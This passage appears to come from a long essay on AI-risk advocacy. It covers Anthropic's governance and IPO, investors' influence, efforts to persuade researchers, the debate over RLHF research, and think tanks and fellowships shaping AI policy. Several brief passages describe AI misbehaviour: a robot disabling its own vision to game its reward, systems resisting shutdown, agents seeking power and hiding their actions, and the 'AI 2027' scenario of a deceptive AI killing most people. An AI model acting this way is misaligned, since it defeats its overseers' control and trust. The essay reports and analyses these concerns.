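The trust has also chosen people known mainly for running businesses, such as Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief at Microsoft and General Motors. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety, and adds that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Experienced executives may still be useful if they are willing to stand up to a chief executive, which a researcher who understands the danger may be bad at. There is no public case yet of the trust's directors outvoting the founders on safety.

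Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, which gives its board some protection. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Musk's purchase of Twitter to show the difference. Musk offered so much more than Twitter seemed to be worth that its directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. But Anthropic has wide freedom to decide how it measures the public benefit, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks the real test will come when that benefit is expensive.

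Money can put pressure on a company even without votes, because one with large bills has to keep selling, whoever elects its directors. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion in contractual commitments fell due in the 12 months after September 2026. Almost all of the $900 billion is for computing power and related infrastructure.

### What the careful investors got

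The rules that protect Anthropic from careless shareholders also limit the power of careful ones. Moskovitz was a board observer, so he could attend meetings but not vote. When the company went public, he issued a statement to the press, as any outside critic could, saying that he and Tuna had "invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down.

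Tallinn's position is similar. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic held back its most capable model, Mythos, and Hsu asked Tallinn whether he had played a part. Tallinn said he had not, at least not directly. He said that each stakeholder had "less and less voice" as the company grew, and that events moved so fast they were hard to follow without living nearby. He also did not think he could make a company do something it didn't want to do.

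By the time of the public sale in November 2026, displacing other investors meant almost nothing. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the range it had first proposed, and *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the sale was the largest on record. A worried investor with $40 million would have supplied less than 0.04 per cent of the total, and someone else would have bought the same shares. Buying them would have done almost no harm and given the investor no influence. The profits could still be useful, as *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) puts the company's value at $1.6 trillion after its first week of trading. Forbes.kz credits Anthropic with making Tallinn a billionaire, though Semafor was already calling him one in 2023.

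Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed". He thought Anthropic was much more careful than the other companies he had seen, and credited it with holding back its chatbot, Claude, while it dealt with safety problems. But the companies whose leaders were worried in private would not support public steps to address the danger, such as the pause he had called for that spring. He was no longer sure anyone should be building such systems, and wanted governments to limit the computing power used to train them.

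He has not gone back to Plan A. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement against developing superintelligence without broad support from scientists and the public. By 2026, with the American government reluctant to regulate, he told Hsu that he was turning to building public demand for rules. He still saw the delay of Mythos as the first serious exception to his view that companies would not restrain themselves, and hoped it would ease the pressure on other companies. He blamed the earlier failures on the race between companies, which does not end when an investor persuades one chief executive to be careful.

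"Failed" may be too harsh a word for Tallinn's 2021 investment. Without him, Anthropic's founders might have accepted a more demanding investor, who might have insisted on control and left no room for the trust. But later investors such as Amazon and Google accepted shares without votes, so an investor did not have to be worried about AI risk to agree to unusual terms. Tallinn told Hsu that in this field it is much easier to be sure of having an effect than to be sure that the effect is good.

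### A warning that doubled as an investment case

Investors are also an audience for AI risk arguments, and they hear a version that suits them. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's filing mentions existential risk only briefly and makes the company sound as normal as possible. Human extinction is awkward to include in a prospectus, which has to list the risks to shareholders' money.

Leopold Aschenbrenner presented AI as both a danger and an opportunity. He had worked for FTX's charitable fund and then on OpenAI's safety team, until OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He based much of the case on extrapolation. He estimated that the computing power used to train the best models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and that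 better methods added about as much again. Over four years, each would bring a 100-fold gain, and together a 10,000-fold gain. He expected further gains from turning chatbots into agents that could work on their own.

After that, he argued, automated AI researchers could compress a decade of progress into a year or less. He warned that nobody had a reliable way to control systems much smarter than people, and that the AI companies were guarding their secrets badly against foreign spies. He expected the American government to take charge of the effort eventually. But he thought the control problem could be solved and that the United States had to stay ahead of China, so he did not call for a halt.

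Aschenbrenner also predicted that companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips, data centres and electricity. He started an investment fund, with the same name as the essays, which bought shares in businesses that would profit from this spending, such as chip makers and power companies. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. By the summer of 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that it had gained 47 per cent after fees in the first half of the year, while the main American share index rose by about 6 per cent.

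This strategy differed from Tallinn's. Someone who buys a power company's shares on the stock market gets no say in how OpenAI trains its models and doesn't displace anyone who has a say. The purchase may even add slightly to the boom, because a higher share price makes it cheaper for suppliers to raise money.

Aschenbrenner profits from the fund if other people come to believe his forecasts and bid up the same shares, which is a reason to discount his confidence. But unlike most people who make predictions about AI, he also loses money if he is wrong. The fund's early profits are decent evidence that he was right about spending, but they aren't evidence either way about whether people will lose control of AI, because the fund could earn the same return even if the control problem turned out to be easy. An investor who liked the chapters on electricity and chips could skip the one on safety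 and still make money.

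## Changing the message or the offer for sceptical researchers

Like Aschenbrenner's investors, AI researchers could ignore the danger and still prosper. Thane Ruthenis, a writer on LessWrong, thought most researchers at the leading companies had already heard the AI risk argument and dismissed it. So in *Reshaping the AI Industry* (2022), Ruthenis looked for other ways to influence them.

### Ways to move an industry

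Ruthenis started from an estimate that other AI research outweighed safety research by 49 to 1. If that is right, safety research is 2 per cent of the total, and it would double if every researcher spent another 2 per cent of their time on it.

One approach is to tell researchers or managers directly that their work is dangerous and ask them to change it. Ruthenis expected this to be hard, but thought it worthwhile with the few people who produce much of the field's progress. Another approach is to ask governments or the public to put pressure on the companies. Ruthenis was warier of this, because lobbying might lead to a badly aimed ban full of loopholes, and would make researchers less willing to listen.

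A sideways appeal offers people other reasons to work on safety, such as good pay, a flexible job, or a young field where newcomers can still make a name for themselves. Ruthenis did not expect it to attract the top researchers, but thought it might bring in many people early in their careers. These offers also help a straightforward appeal, since someone asked to give up a project is more likely to agree if a better job is waiting.

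Safety researchers can also choose problems that appeal to the industry. Companies like research that has measurable results, divides into separate tasks and makes money. Ruthenis thought the best candidate was mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the individual parts of a trained AI system do. Ruthenis did not mind if such research also made AI more powerful, because the safety field was so small that its contribution would be "a rounding error".

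The most ambitious idea was to change what researchers regard as good work. Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, had pointed out that people who have only seen bridges made from piles of wood may not realise what to worry about in a bigger one. Once they have seen an engineer analyse a bridge, they notice when nobody has analysed one. Another proposal was to pay leading researchers to spend three months working on how to control AI, and to offer a very large prize for a solution. The researchers would probably fail, but they would learn how hard the problem was.

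Ruthenis ruled out lying and manipulation, and suggested testing a plan by asking whether it would still work if everyone knew about it and the reasoning behind it. A sideways appeal can pass this test, because a recruiter can openly say why the field wants more people. One commenter argued that even if every AI company took the risk seriously, somebody would still have to solve the technical problem before computing became so cheap that a hobbyist could build a dangerous system.

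### Persuading novices and reframing for experts

For straightforward appeals, Ruthenis distinguished persuasion from framing. Persuasion gives people new beliefs or changes existing ones, while framing changes how much weight they put on beliefs they already hold.

Suppose a researcher rates the benefits of more powerful AI at +10 and the dangers at −8, and gives the benefits 80 per cent of the weight. Their overall opinion is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 8, or +6.4. If someone persuades them that the dangers are −12, their opinion falls only to +5.6. If someone instead persuades them to weigh benefits and dangers equally, without changing either of their original ratings, it falls to +1.

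The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why framing might appeal to someone addressing experts. Ruthenis went further, writing that persuasion is very ineffective on people who know a subject well and that framing works better the more they know.

The claim that framing works better on knowledgeable people rests on less evidence than it seems to. Ruthenis took it from Harris (2021), *Effective Strategies for Changing Public Opinion*, a review for the Sentience Institute, which studies how advocates can widen people's moral concern, especially for animals. Harris cites only one experiment for it, on welfare policy, published by the political scientist Thomas Nelson and colleagues in 1997. Other studies had found that knowledge makes people harder to persuade. Harris concluded only that framing might work where persuasion had failed, and vice versa.

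Other framing experiments have found larger effects on people who knew less. *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman, 2022) describes the persuasion literature as fragmented, "with few generalizable findings". The knowledgeable people in Nelson's experiment also differed from AI researchers, because they knew the arguments about welfare but did not run the welfare system or expect to lose their jobs if they changed their minds.

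Both methods usually have small effects. Harris reports an analysis of 136 papers which found that describing the same choice as lives saved rather than lives lost shifted people's answers by 0.31 standard deviations (0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium). People typically keep between a third and two thirds of any change in attitude after four to six weeks.

Two other findings in the review may matter more for sceptical researchers. People who have seen someone refute a weak argument for a view become more resistant to later arguments for it. A researcher who has heard a colleague refute the *Terminator* version of AI risk may therefore be harder to convince with Bostrom's. People also resist more when they know in advance that someone means to persuade them, so the openness Ruthenis recommends can make researchers more resistant.

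### Other words for the same danger

Ruthenis advised against talking to researchers about AGI or superintelligences taking over the world, because they would find it embarrassing. Ruthenis thought most of the arguments work just as well with more precise descriptions. For example, an engineer could say that a system trained to get a high score will sometimes get it in ways its designers did not intend, and that a more capable system will find more of these ways. A researcher can test that in an afternoon. They can also accept it without considering extinction, as happened when Hobbhahn left extinction out of his conversations with academics.

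Tallinn, who was already lending his reputation to the argument, proposed a different change of wording at an effective altruism conference in 2018. He wanted to call AI an environmental risk to widen the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in public without losing standing. The window had already widened enough to include some form of AI safety, he said, but unemployment was still the strangest worry about AI that people could raise in respectable company.

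Tallinn reasoned that people can live only within a narrow range of conditions. A change of a hundred degrees is tiny by astronomical standards, but it would kill everyone within minutes, and a machine that didn't need air or mild weather would have no reason to prevent it. He also saw a diplomatic advantage in this argument, because every country needs a habitable planet. The Asilomar principles of 2017, by contrast, included one on human rights, which he thought could automatically keep the Chinese from joining.

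In the spring of 2022, a competition offered $20,000 in prizes for much shorter arguments, written as single sentences or short paragraphs for machine-learning researchers, technology executives and policymakers. Its organisers, who included Dan Hendrycks, a founder of the Center for AI Safety, expected executives to ask what to fund and whom to hire, and researchers to ask what to study. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the organisers were paying for arguments that convinced people, whether or not they were true, and only for arguments on one side. Judges can reject false entries, but a single sentence has too little room for the qualifications. A one-line argument is also easy to refute, which could leave a researcher more resistant.

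### What gets lost in the retelling

Effective altruists had already worried about their own ideas being distorted. In 2017 Kerry Vaughan of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs much of the movement's outreach, argued in *The Fidelity Model of Spreading Ideas* that people change a complicated idea a little each time they pass it on, and that simple versions spread more easily than accurate ones. The public can then come to associate the movement with views it does not hold. Vaughan recommended judging a way of spreading ideas by how many ideas it can convey, how much detail it allows, whether listeners are in a setting where they might change their minds, and whether the speaker can learn of misunderstandings and correct them.

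Tallinn's environmental framing did well on these tests with the audience he proposed it to. They knew why a superintelligence might pursue goals that had nothing to do with people, he had time to explain the point about temperature, and anyone who was confused could ask. He changed only the frame, by stressing a different consequence of beliefs they already held.

Suppose a listener tells a minister that AI is an environmental risk, and the minister tells an official. Neither the minister nor the official has heard why a machine would want to change the atmosphere or why nobody could switch it off. They will probably think of the electricity and water that data centres use. The official might then draft a good rule on efficient cooling, but it would do nothing to keep AI under control.

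### What researchers said when someone asked

In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had presented work at one of two leading conferences. Gates explained the main arguments about AI risk to them and asked for their objections. Three quarters thought AI would eventually become advanced enough to do something like a chief executive's job. Fifty-eight per cent accepted the argument that it is hard to give such a system the right goals, and 54 per cent accepted the claim that it would have reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire power.

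Five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. People tend to be polite to their interviewers, so the true figures may be lower. Even so, they are higher than one would expect if, as Ruthenis claimed, insiders had already heard the argument and rejected it. Most of these researchers, though experts on machine learning, had never heard of AI alignment, so even by Ruthenis's rule an explanation might have suited them better than a new frame.

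Gates and Collin Burns, a machine-learning researcher, followed this up later in 2022 by asking 28 researchers to rate eight readings and talks on AI risk. The researchers preferred technical material written by and for machine-learning researchers to philosophical material. They particularly liked *More Is Different for AI*, in which Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley argues that AI systems can develop new kinds of behaviour as they grow. The study cannot separate the effect of the argument from that of its author. Steinhardt is also a machine-learning researcher, so some of them may have been responding to a colleague's endorsement.

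Larger surveys show opinion moving in the same direction. AI Impacts, a research group that polls authors at leading conferences, found that the share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 69 per cent in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The share was about the same in late 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was 5 per cent, and between 38 and 51 per cent of them, depending on how the question was worded, put it at 10 per cent or more.

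Researchers who agree that the risk deserves study do not necessarily want AI development to stop. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose 2009 panel had been dismissive, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Seventy per cent opposed a halt to AGI research lasting until AGI could be fully controlled. All these surveys came before the AI breakthroughs of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

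### *Concrete Problems* and the growth of practical safety work

The most successful reframing for researchers was the technical paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané published in June 2016. They came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and wrote that discussing accidents did not require extreme scenarios about superintelligence.

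"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used a cleaning robot as its main example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter. If its designers rewarded it for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision. It could not ask its owner about every object before throwing it away, so it had to learn from a little supervision. It might try using a wet mop on an electrical socket, or learn habits in an office that would be dangerous on a factory floor. For each problem, the paper suggested experiments that a doctoral student could run.

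By Vaughan's standards, the paper preserved much of Bostrom's argument. A robot that closes its eyes shows how a system can pursue the goal it was given instead of the one its designers meant, which is central to that argument. But the robot does not plan, gather resources or resist being switched off. A reader could work on all five problems for years and still think talk of extinction was silly.

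The companies then built teams for this kind of work. Amodei ran OpenAI's safety team, and Christiano eventually led its work on aligning language models (Filan, 2021). At DeepMind, Shane Legg started a safety team that mainly recruited people from outside conventional machine learning, because few of the company's scientists took AGI seriously. Having such a team did not change what a company said in public. Someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 later recalled that the company guided researchers who were asked about extinction by outsiders to dismiss it as science-fiction alarmism, and that changing this took months of internal argument.

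The best-known technique the teams produced is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An AI system produces two answers, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, a second system learns to score answers by predicting what people will prefer. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73 per cent. The developers then adjust the first system so that its answers score highly.

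In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Legg and others used this method to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define. It took about 900 human choices. The method appealed on safety grounds because nobody had to write down a goal, the step where Bostrom and Russell expected mistakes. But the system learns to produce what people approve of, and people can approve of an answer that only looks right. Christiano saw the method as a first step towards "scalable oversight", in which AI assistants would help people judge work too difficult to judge alone.

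### Ngo's charge that safety work built the chatbots

Ruthenis had expected safety researchers' contribution to capabilities to be negligible. Ngo (2026) argues in *What just happened?* that it was one of the main forces in the field. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, includes himself in the criticism. He admits that he once downvoted a post criticising the safety community's silence about AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

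Ngo writes that OpenAI's work on human feedback moved from toy tasks to language models, and that it was hard to distinguish from what someone would do to make AI as capable as possible. Amodei meanwhile argued for larger language models, partly because safety researchers needed a system capable of useful conversation. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted one strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values". Schulman's team then built WebGPT, which could look things up online. Some researchers joined the project because they thought it would make AI more honest. A member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

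DeepMind followed a similar path. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, joined and persuaded colleagues to take language models seriously. In 2020 he helped start the company's first large language model, and he later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback. Hassabis said afterwards that the team had needed training on human feedback to make a real chatbot. Anthropic's first paper was titled *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Ngo objects that Anthropic was inventing an assistant so that it would have something to make safe, rather than making an existing one safer.

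Ngo says the meaning of "safety" also drifted. At the companies, it came to include stopping chatbots from writing pornography or giving offensive answers, which he says might less charitably be called "brand safety". Vaughan had described this kind of loss of fidelity, and here it happened inside the field that was supposed to preserve the idea.

Ngo thinks large-scale effects are too hard to calculate, so he does not claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world. He is more confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals should not be trusted with power. He thinks pay, prestige and fear of criticising powerful people led researchers to rationalise what they already wanted to do. He says prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

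If he is right, sideways appeals have a serious flaw, because people who come for the pay and standing may leave safety work for the same reasons. In a comment on the essay, Jan Kulveit, of a small research group in Prague, argued that people also get no credit for holding back. In early 2023 his group had several ideas for making language models more capable, including letting them think in writing. The group decided not to write up these ideas, and for the next few years it struggled to keep staff and raise money.

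Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, accepted much of the history but not the conclusion. He argued that researchers have to study a simple method before a complicated one, or they will not know which part of the complicated one is working. He also thought almost any progress on making AI do what people want would help sell it. He thought an account of the benefits was missing. He said that today's systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, that they write out something like their reasoning in words people can read, and that they can help with research that is hard to grade. Ngo replied that most of what had gone better than expected was luck.

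Ngo made some concessions on other points. He withdrew a claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an important paper on scaling, after readers gave him evidence to the contrary. He also learned that Yudkowsky had praised one of the papers on human feedback, partly because it measured how the method broke down when pushed too far. This moved him slightly towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

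### Christiano's defence, and the facts in dispute

Christiano had answered an earlier version of this criticism. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he wrote that he still stood behind his reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He did not think all research on human feedback was good for safety, and wanted people to reject the "vague association" between the two. But he thought the research's side effects on capabilities had been small. His main opponent in the comments was Oliver Habryka, whose case Ngo endorses.

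Christiano and Habryka first disagreed about whether ChatGPT needed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano thought that training it to imitate good dialogues would have worked nearly as well. OpenAI had released one model trained largely by imitation and a successor trained with reinforcement learning, and he had seen comparisons that showed a modest difference between them. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and behaved so aggressively in February 2023 that he considered it commercially unviable. He believed Microsoft had not used RLHF, but he was relying on an outsider's guess.

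Ngo cites an OpenAI result in which people preferred the answers of a small model trained on feedback to those of a version of GPT-3 with more than 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). He treats that version of GPT-3 as already trained by imitation. If it was not, the result shows only that some extra training helps, which Christiano never denied. A later experiment supports Christiano's view. In May 2023, researchers at Meta and several universities trained a model called LIMA by imitation on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. In 65 per cent of comparisons, people liked its answers at least as much as those of a successor to GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on feedback. However, LIMA started from a newer underlying model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

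Another dispute is about who would have built it otherwise. Christiano thought that Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning, would obviously have done this or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was himself motivated by safety and might have stopped if someone had argued forcefully enough. He added that in the year and a half after GPT-3 came out, no other capabilities-focused company, except perhaps Anthropic, had set up the same kind of training. Ngo makes the point more generally, arguing that safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic could each say somebody else would do it, though that person was usually another safety researcher.

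Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the size of ChatGPT's effect than their tone suggests. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and he estimated total investment for 2023 at $200–500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept the resulting increase of 2 to 5 per cent. He thought it would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the extra money would be three to five times as harmful as the average AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. If the effect grows in proportion, Christiano's one or two weeks becomes three to ten. Habryka also saw some chance that ChatGPT had started a race that would make a much bigger difference, which neither man could estimate reliably.

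Christiano also argued that the delay might not have been worthwhile. If researchers leave easy improvements alone, they accumulate while computers get cheaper, and somebody eventually makes them all at once. He thought this would give people less warning of what AI could do and less time to react. Ngo calls this a dangerous argument because it can justify speeding up almost anything. He says people in the field have used it to defend faster algorithms, more investment and better public understanding, which leaves little to slow progress down later. One reader objected that progress at each level of capability would still be slower if the world reached that level when it had fewer chips.

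No single experiment could settle all this. Training the same underlying model both ways and comparing the results would help with the first question, but it couldn't show whether another team would have built ChatGPT a year later, since we can't rerun history. The benefits of the early work are just as uncertain, because the case for it depended on its leading to methods that would let people supervise AI more capable than themselves. Ngo says those methods essentially never came, while Marks is still working on them.

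The quarrel became more personal in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, appointed Christiano to its board. Ngo said association with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to behave with low integrity, and he left an online forum they shared. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano wrote that no part of the industry was on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. One of his reasons was that companies now use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to seek power and hide what they had done.

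## Reaching policymakers through advisers, fellowships and briefings

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal read Sam Altman a sentence from years earlier in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. Ten weeks later Blumenthal held another hearing, with Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei as witnesses, and talked about losing control of AI.

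Legislators deal with many subjects, and they rely on their staff to explain what a sentence like Altman's means. Someone who wants them to hear the AI risk argument can fund a think tank whose experts officials already trust, or a fellow who works in a legislator's own office, so that legislators hear the argument as advice from a colleague.

### CSET and the security officials

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that advises the government on AI and national security. Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of Yudkowsky's institute, evaluated the grant for Open Philanthropy. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the American intelligence agencies' research organisation. His colleagues included a former CIA analyst, a former appeals-court judge and Helen Toner,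 who later helped to dismiss Altman from OpenAI. Most of these people had backgrounds that Pentagon officials would find credible.

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains its grant to the center (CSET). Open Philanthropy thought security officials cared too much about having better technology than other countries, which does not prevent accidents or arms races. It hoped better-advised officials would take those dangers seriously. It also worried that CSET might draw so much attention to AI that the government would regulate it too early.

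Matheny left for the White House in 2021, where he held three posts at once, according to The Wire China (2024). Ben Buchanan, another member of the founding team, became the White House's special adviser on AI. Open Philanthropy had written that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left, but it gave the center another $38.9 million in August 2021.

These appointments show that the administration valued CSET's people, but they don't show that their advice changed any decisions. The decision they most plausibly influenced was the October 2022 restrictions on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. CSET researchers had argued that China could not make the best equipment itself, so the United States and its allies could control the supply. However, officials who only wanted to stay ahead of China had enough reason to impose them. Open Philanthropy had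 hoped CSET would temper this preoccupation with staying ahead.

### Fellows in Congress

Remco Zwetsloot, who helped launch CSET, found that hiring technical people was risky because they had no policy experience, and that it was easier to hire policy people and teach them some AI. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he says this gave him the idea for a fellowship. Open Philanthropy ran the fellowship as a trial, with about $2.9 million for the first class in 2022. It then became a separate non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

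Horizon gives its fellows about ten weeks of part-time training in how Washington works and how to write for officials. Fellows and host offices then interview each other, and Horizon pays matched fellows to work full time in their host offices for a year or two. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year in 2023, and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the figure as $130,000.

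In its first call for applicants, Open Philanthropy said that fellows in Congress would research technical subjects, draft bills, prepare members for hearings and build coalitions. Offices get an expert without paying for one, so fellows easily find places. In 2019, 100 offices wanted one of the 30 congressional fellows from an older scientific programme. Some fellows become permanent staff, including 30 of the 130 people placed in Congress by TechCongress, a similar programme with a broader technology focus, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025).

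In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the findings. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was working on AI legislation with three other senators, each of whom had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay such salaries. Politico's sources objected that the funder had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that its fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrain the companies now. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told reporters, "That is a conflict of interest" (Washington Examiner, *Effective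 Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*).

Zwetsloot replied that Horizon takes no positions on policy, leaves the agenda to fellows and their hosts, and refuses money from donors who want particular outcomes. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for their views. Zwetsloot added that some fellows who had worked at AI companies were quite critical of them. Open Philanthropy said it did not screen, train or place the fellows itself.

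That was a fair description of Horizon, but its first class had applied to Open Philanthropy. Zwetsloot says he ran the project independently. A programme can also attract like-minded applicants through its advertisement, without screening for opinions. The 2021 call asked for people interested in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology, and many of those who answered presumably already shared the funder's concerns. The criticism evidently bothered Open Philanthropy. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that it hired more political communications staff around the time it changed its name.

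There is little evidence that a fellow changed a decision about AI. When the Chronicle asked Zwetsloot for highlights of the first year, he named a fellow who had helped run a programme of free Covid tests and masks. In May 2024 Schumer and the three senators published their plan for AI. Its best-known proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development, which is unlikely to be the first priority of someone afraid of superintelligence. Congress then did little until September 2026, when dozens of members proposed rules, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026). Even then, people close to the talks on one Senate bill credited the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Fellows may have helped senators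 understand why the researcher resigned, but nobody has documented this.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Matheny became head of the RAND Corporation in 2022. RAND has advised the American government since the 1940s and has far more standing in Washington than any AI safety group. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, made a first gift of $5.5 million for Matheny to spend as he saw fit, and he put it into policy training and a research fund (*RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*). The table's figure for Good Ventures' gift to Horizon comes from tax filings collected by Granted AI.

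| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.9 million |
| January 2022 | First class of fellows | $2.9 million |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million |
| 2023 | Horizon | $11.8 million |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million |
| 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million |
| After July 2024 | RAND | $6 million |

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No model known at the time had used that many operations.

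In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts for Biden's executive order on AI, particularly for its fourth section. The following September, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) wrote to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, demanding an explanation. The letter says that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before the order was signed, and that the order contained all six recommendations RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to another Senate committee. A RAND spokesperson had said that RAND provided only initial recommendations for some provisions. In DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), the spokesperson describes sharing research with officials as part of RAND's ordinary work.

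The letter is partisan and describes the order as a plan to censor Americans, but its claims about the drafting rest on press reports and public testimony. The six matching recommendations are weaker evidence than they look, because Alstott may have known they were already in the draft. He testified on 19 September, less than six weeks before the signing, when the White House had been working on the order for months.

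The drafts are much better evidence. If Politico's account is right, RAND's advice went into a binding decision, which is more than anyone has shown for CSET or the fellows. We still don't know what the order would have required without RAND. Buchanan, formerly of CSET, was already in the White House and might have wanted similar rules. Biden was also worried about AI himself. His deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that the president had found plenty more to worry about in a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which he watched at Camp David.

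Matheny also had the kind of conflict of interest Stretton complained about. When the president signed the order, Matheny was a member of the trust that helps govern Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to report. He left the trust that December.

The reporting rule ended in January 2025, when Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In April 2024 a RAND paper had warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress pass something more permanent, but Congress did not.

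### Ian Hogarth's essay and the British institute

Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, went into government himself. On 13 April 2023 the Financial Times published his essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He had invested in more than 50 AI companies, including Anthropic, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of the industry. He proposed that governments confine work on the most powerful systems to a secure, isolated facility, which he called "the Island".

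In June the government made him chair of its new AI taskforce, which had £100 million to spend, and said he had agreed to steps to manage his conflicts of interest. He said the department had only one full-time researcher specialising in the most advanced AI. He recruited others and brought Bengio and Paul Christiano onto an advisory board. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models for dangerous abilities. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind, joined to run its research.

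Ministers had announced the taskforce in March, before the essay appeared, and had talked about building up Britain's AI industry as well as about safety. Under Hogarth, safety became its main business, and a different chair might well have spent the money differently. But Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in May, a few days before they signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. He may have wanted a safety body by then and picked Hogarth, an investor who had just written about the subject. The institute is also very different from the Island, since it examines the companies' models but doesn't stop anyone from building them.

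### "AI 2027" and the vice-president

Some officials read the original work themselves. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published "AI 2027". Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. "AI 2027" tells a month-by-month story in which a fictional company uses AI to speed up its own AI research, China steals one of the models, and the company finds signs that its newest system is deceiving it. In one ending, the company carries on because China is close behind, and by 2030 the AI has killed almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and regains control, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

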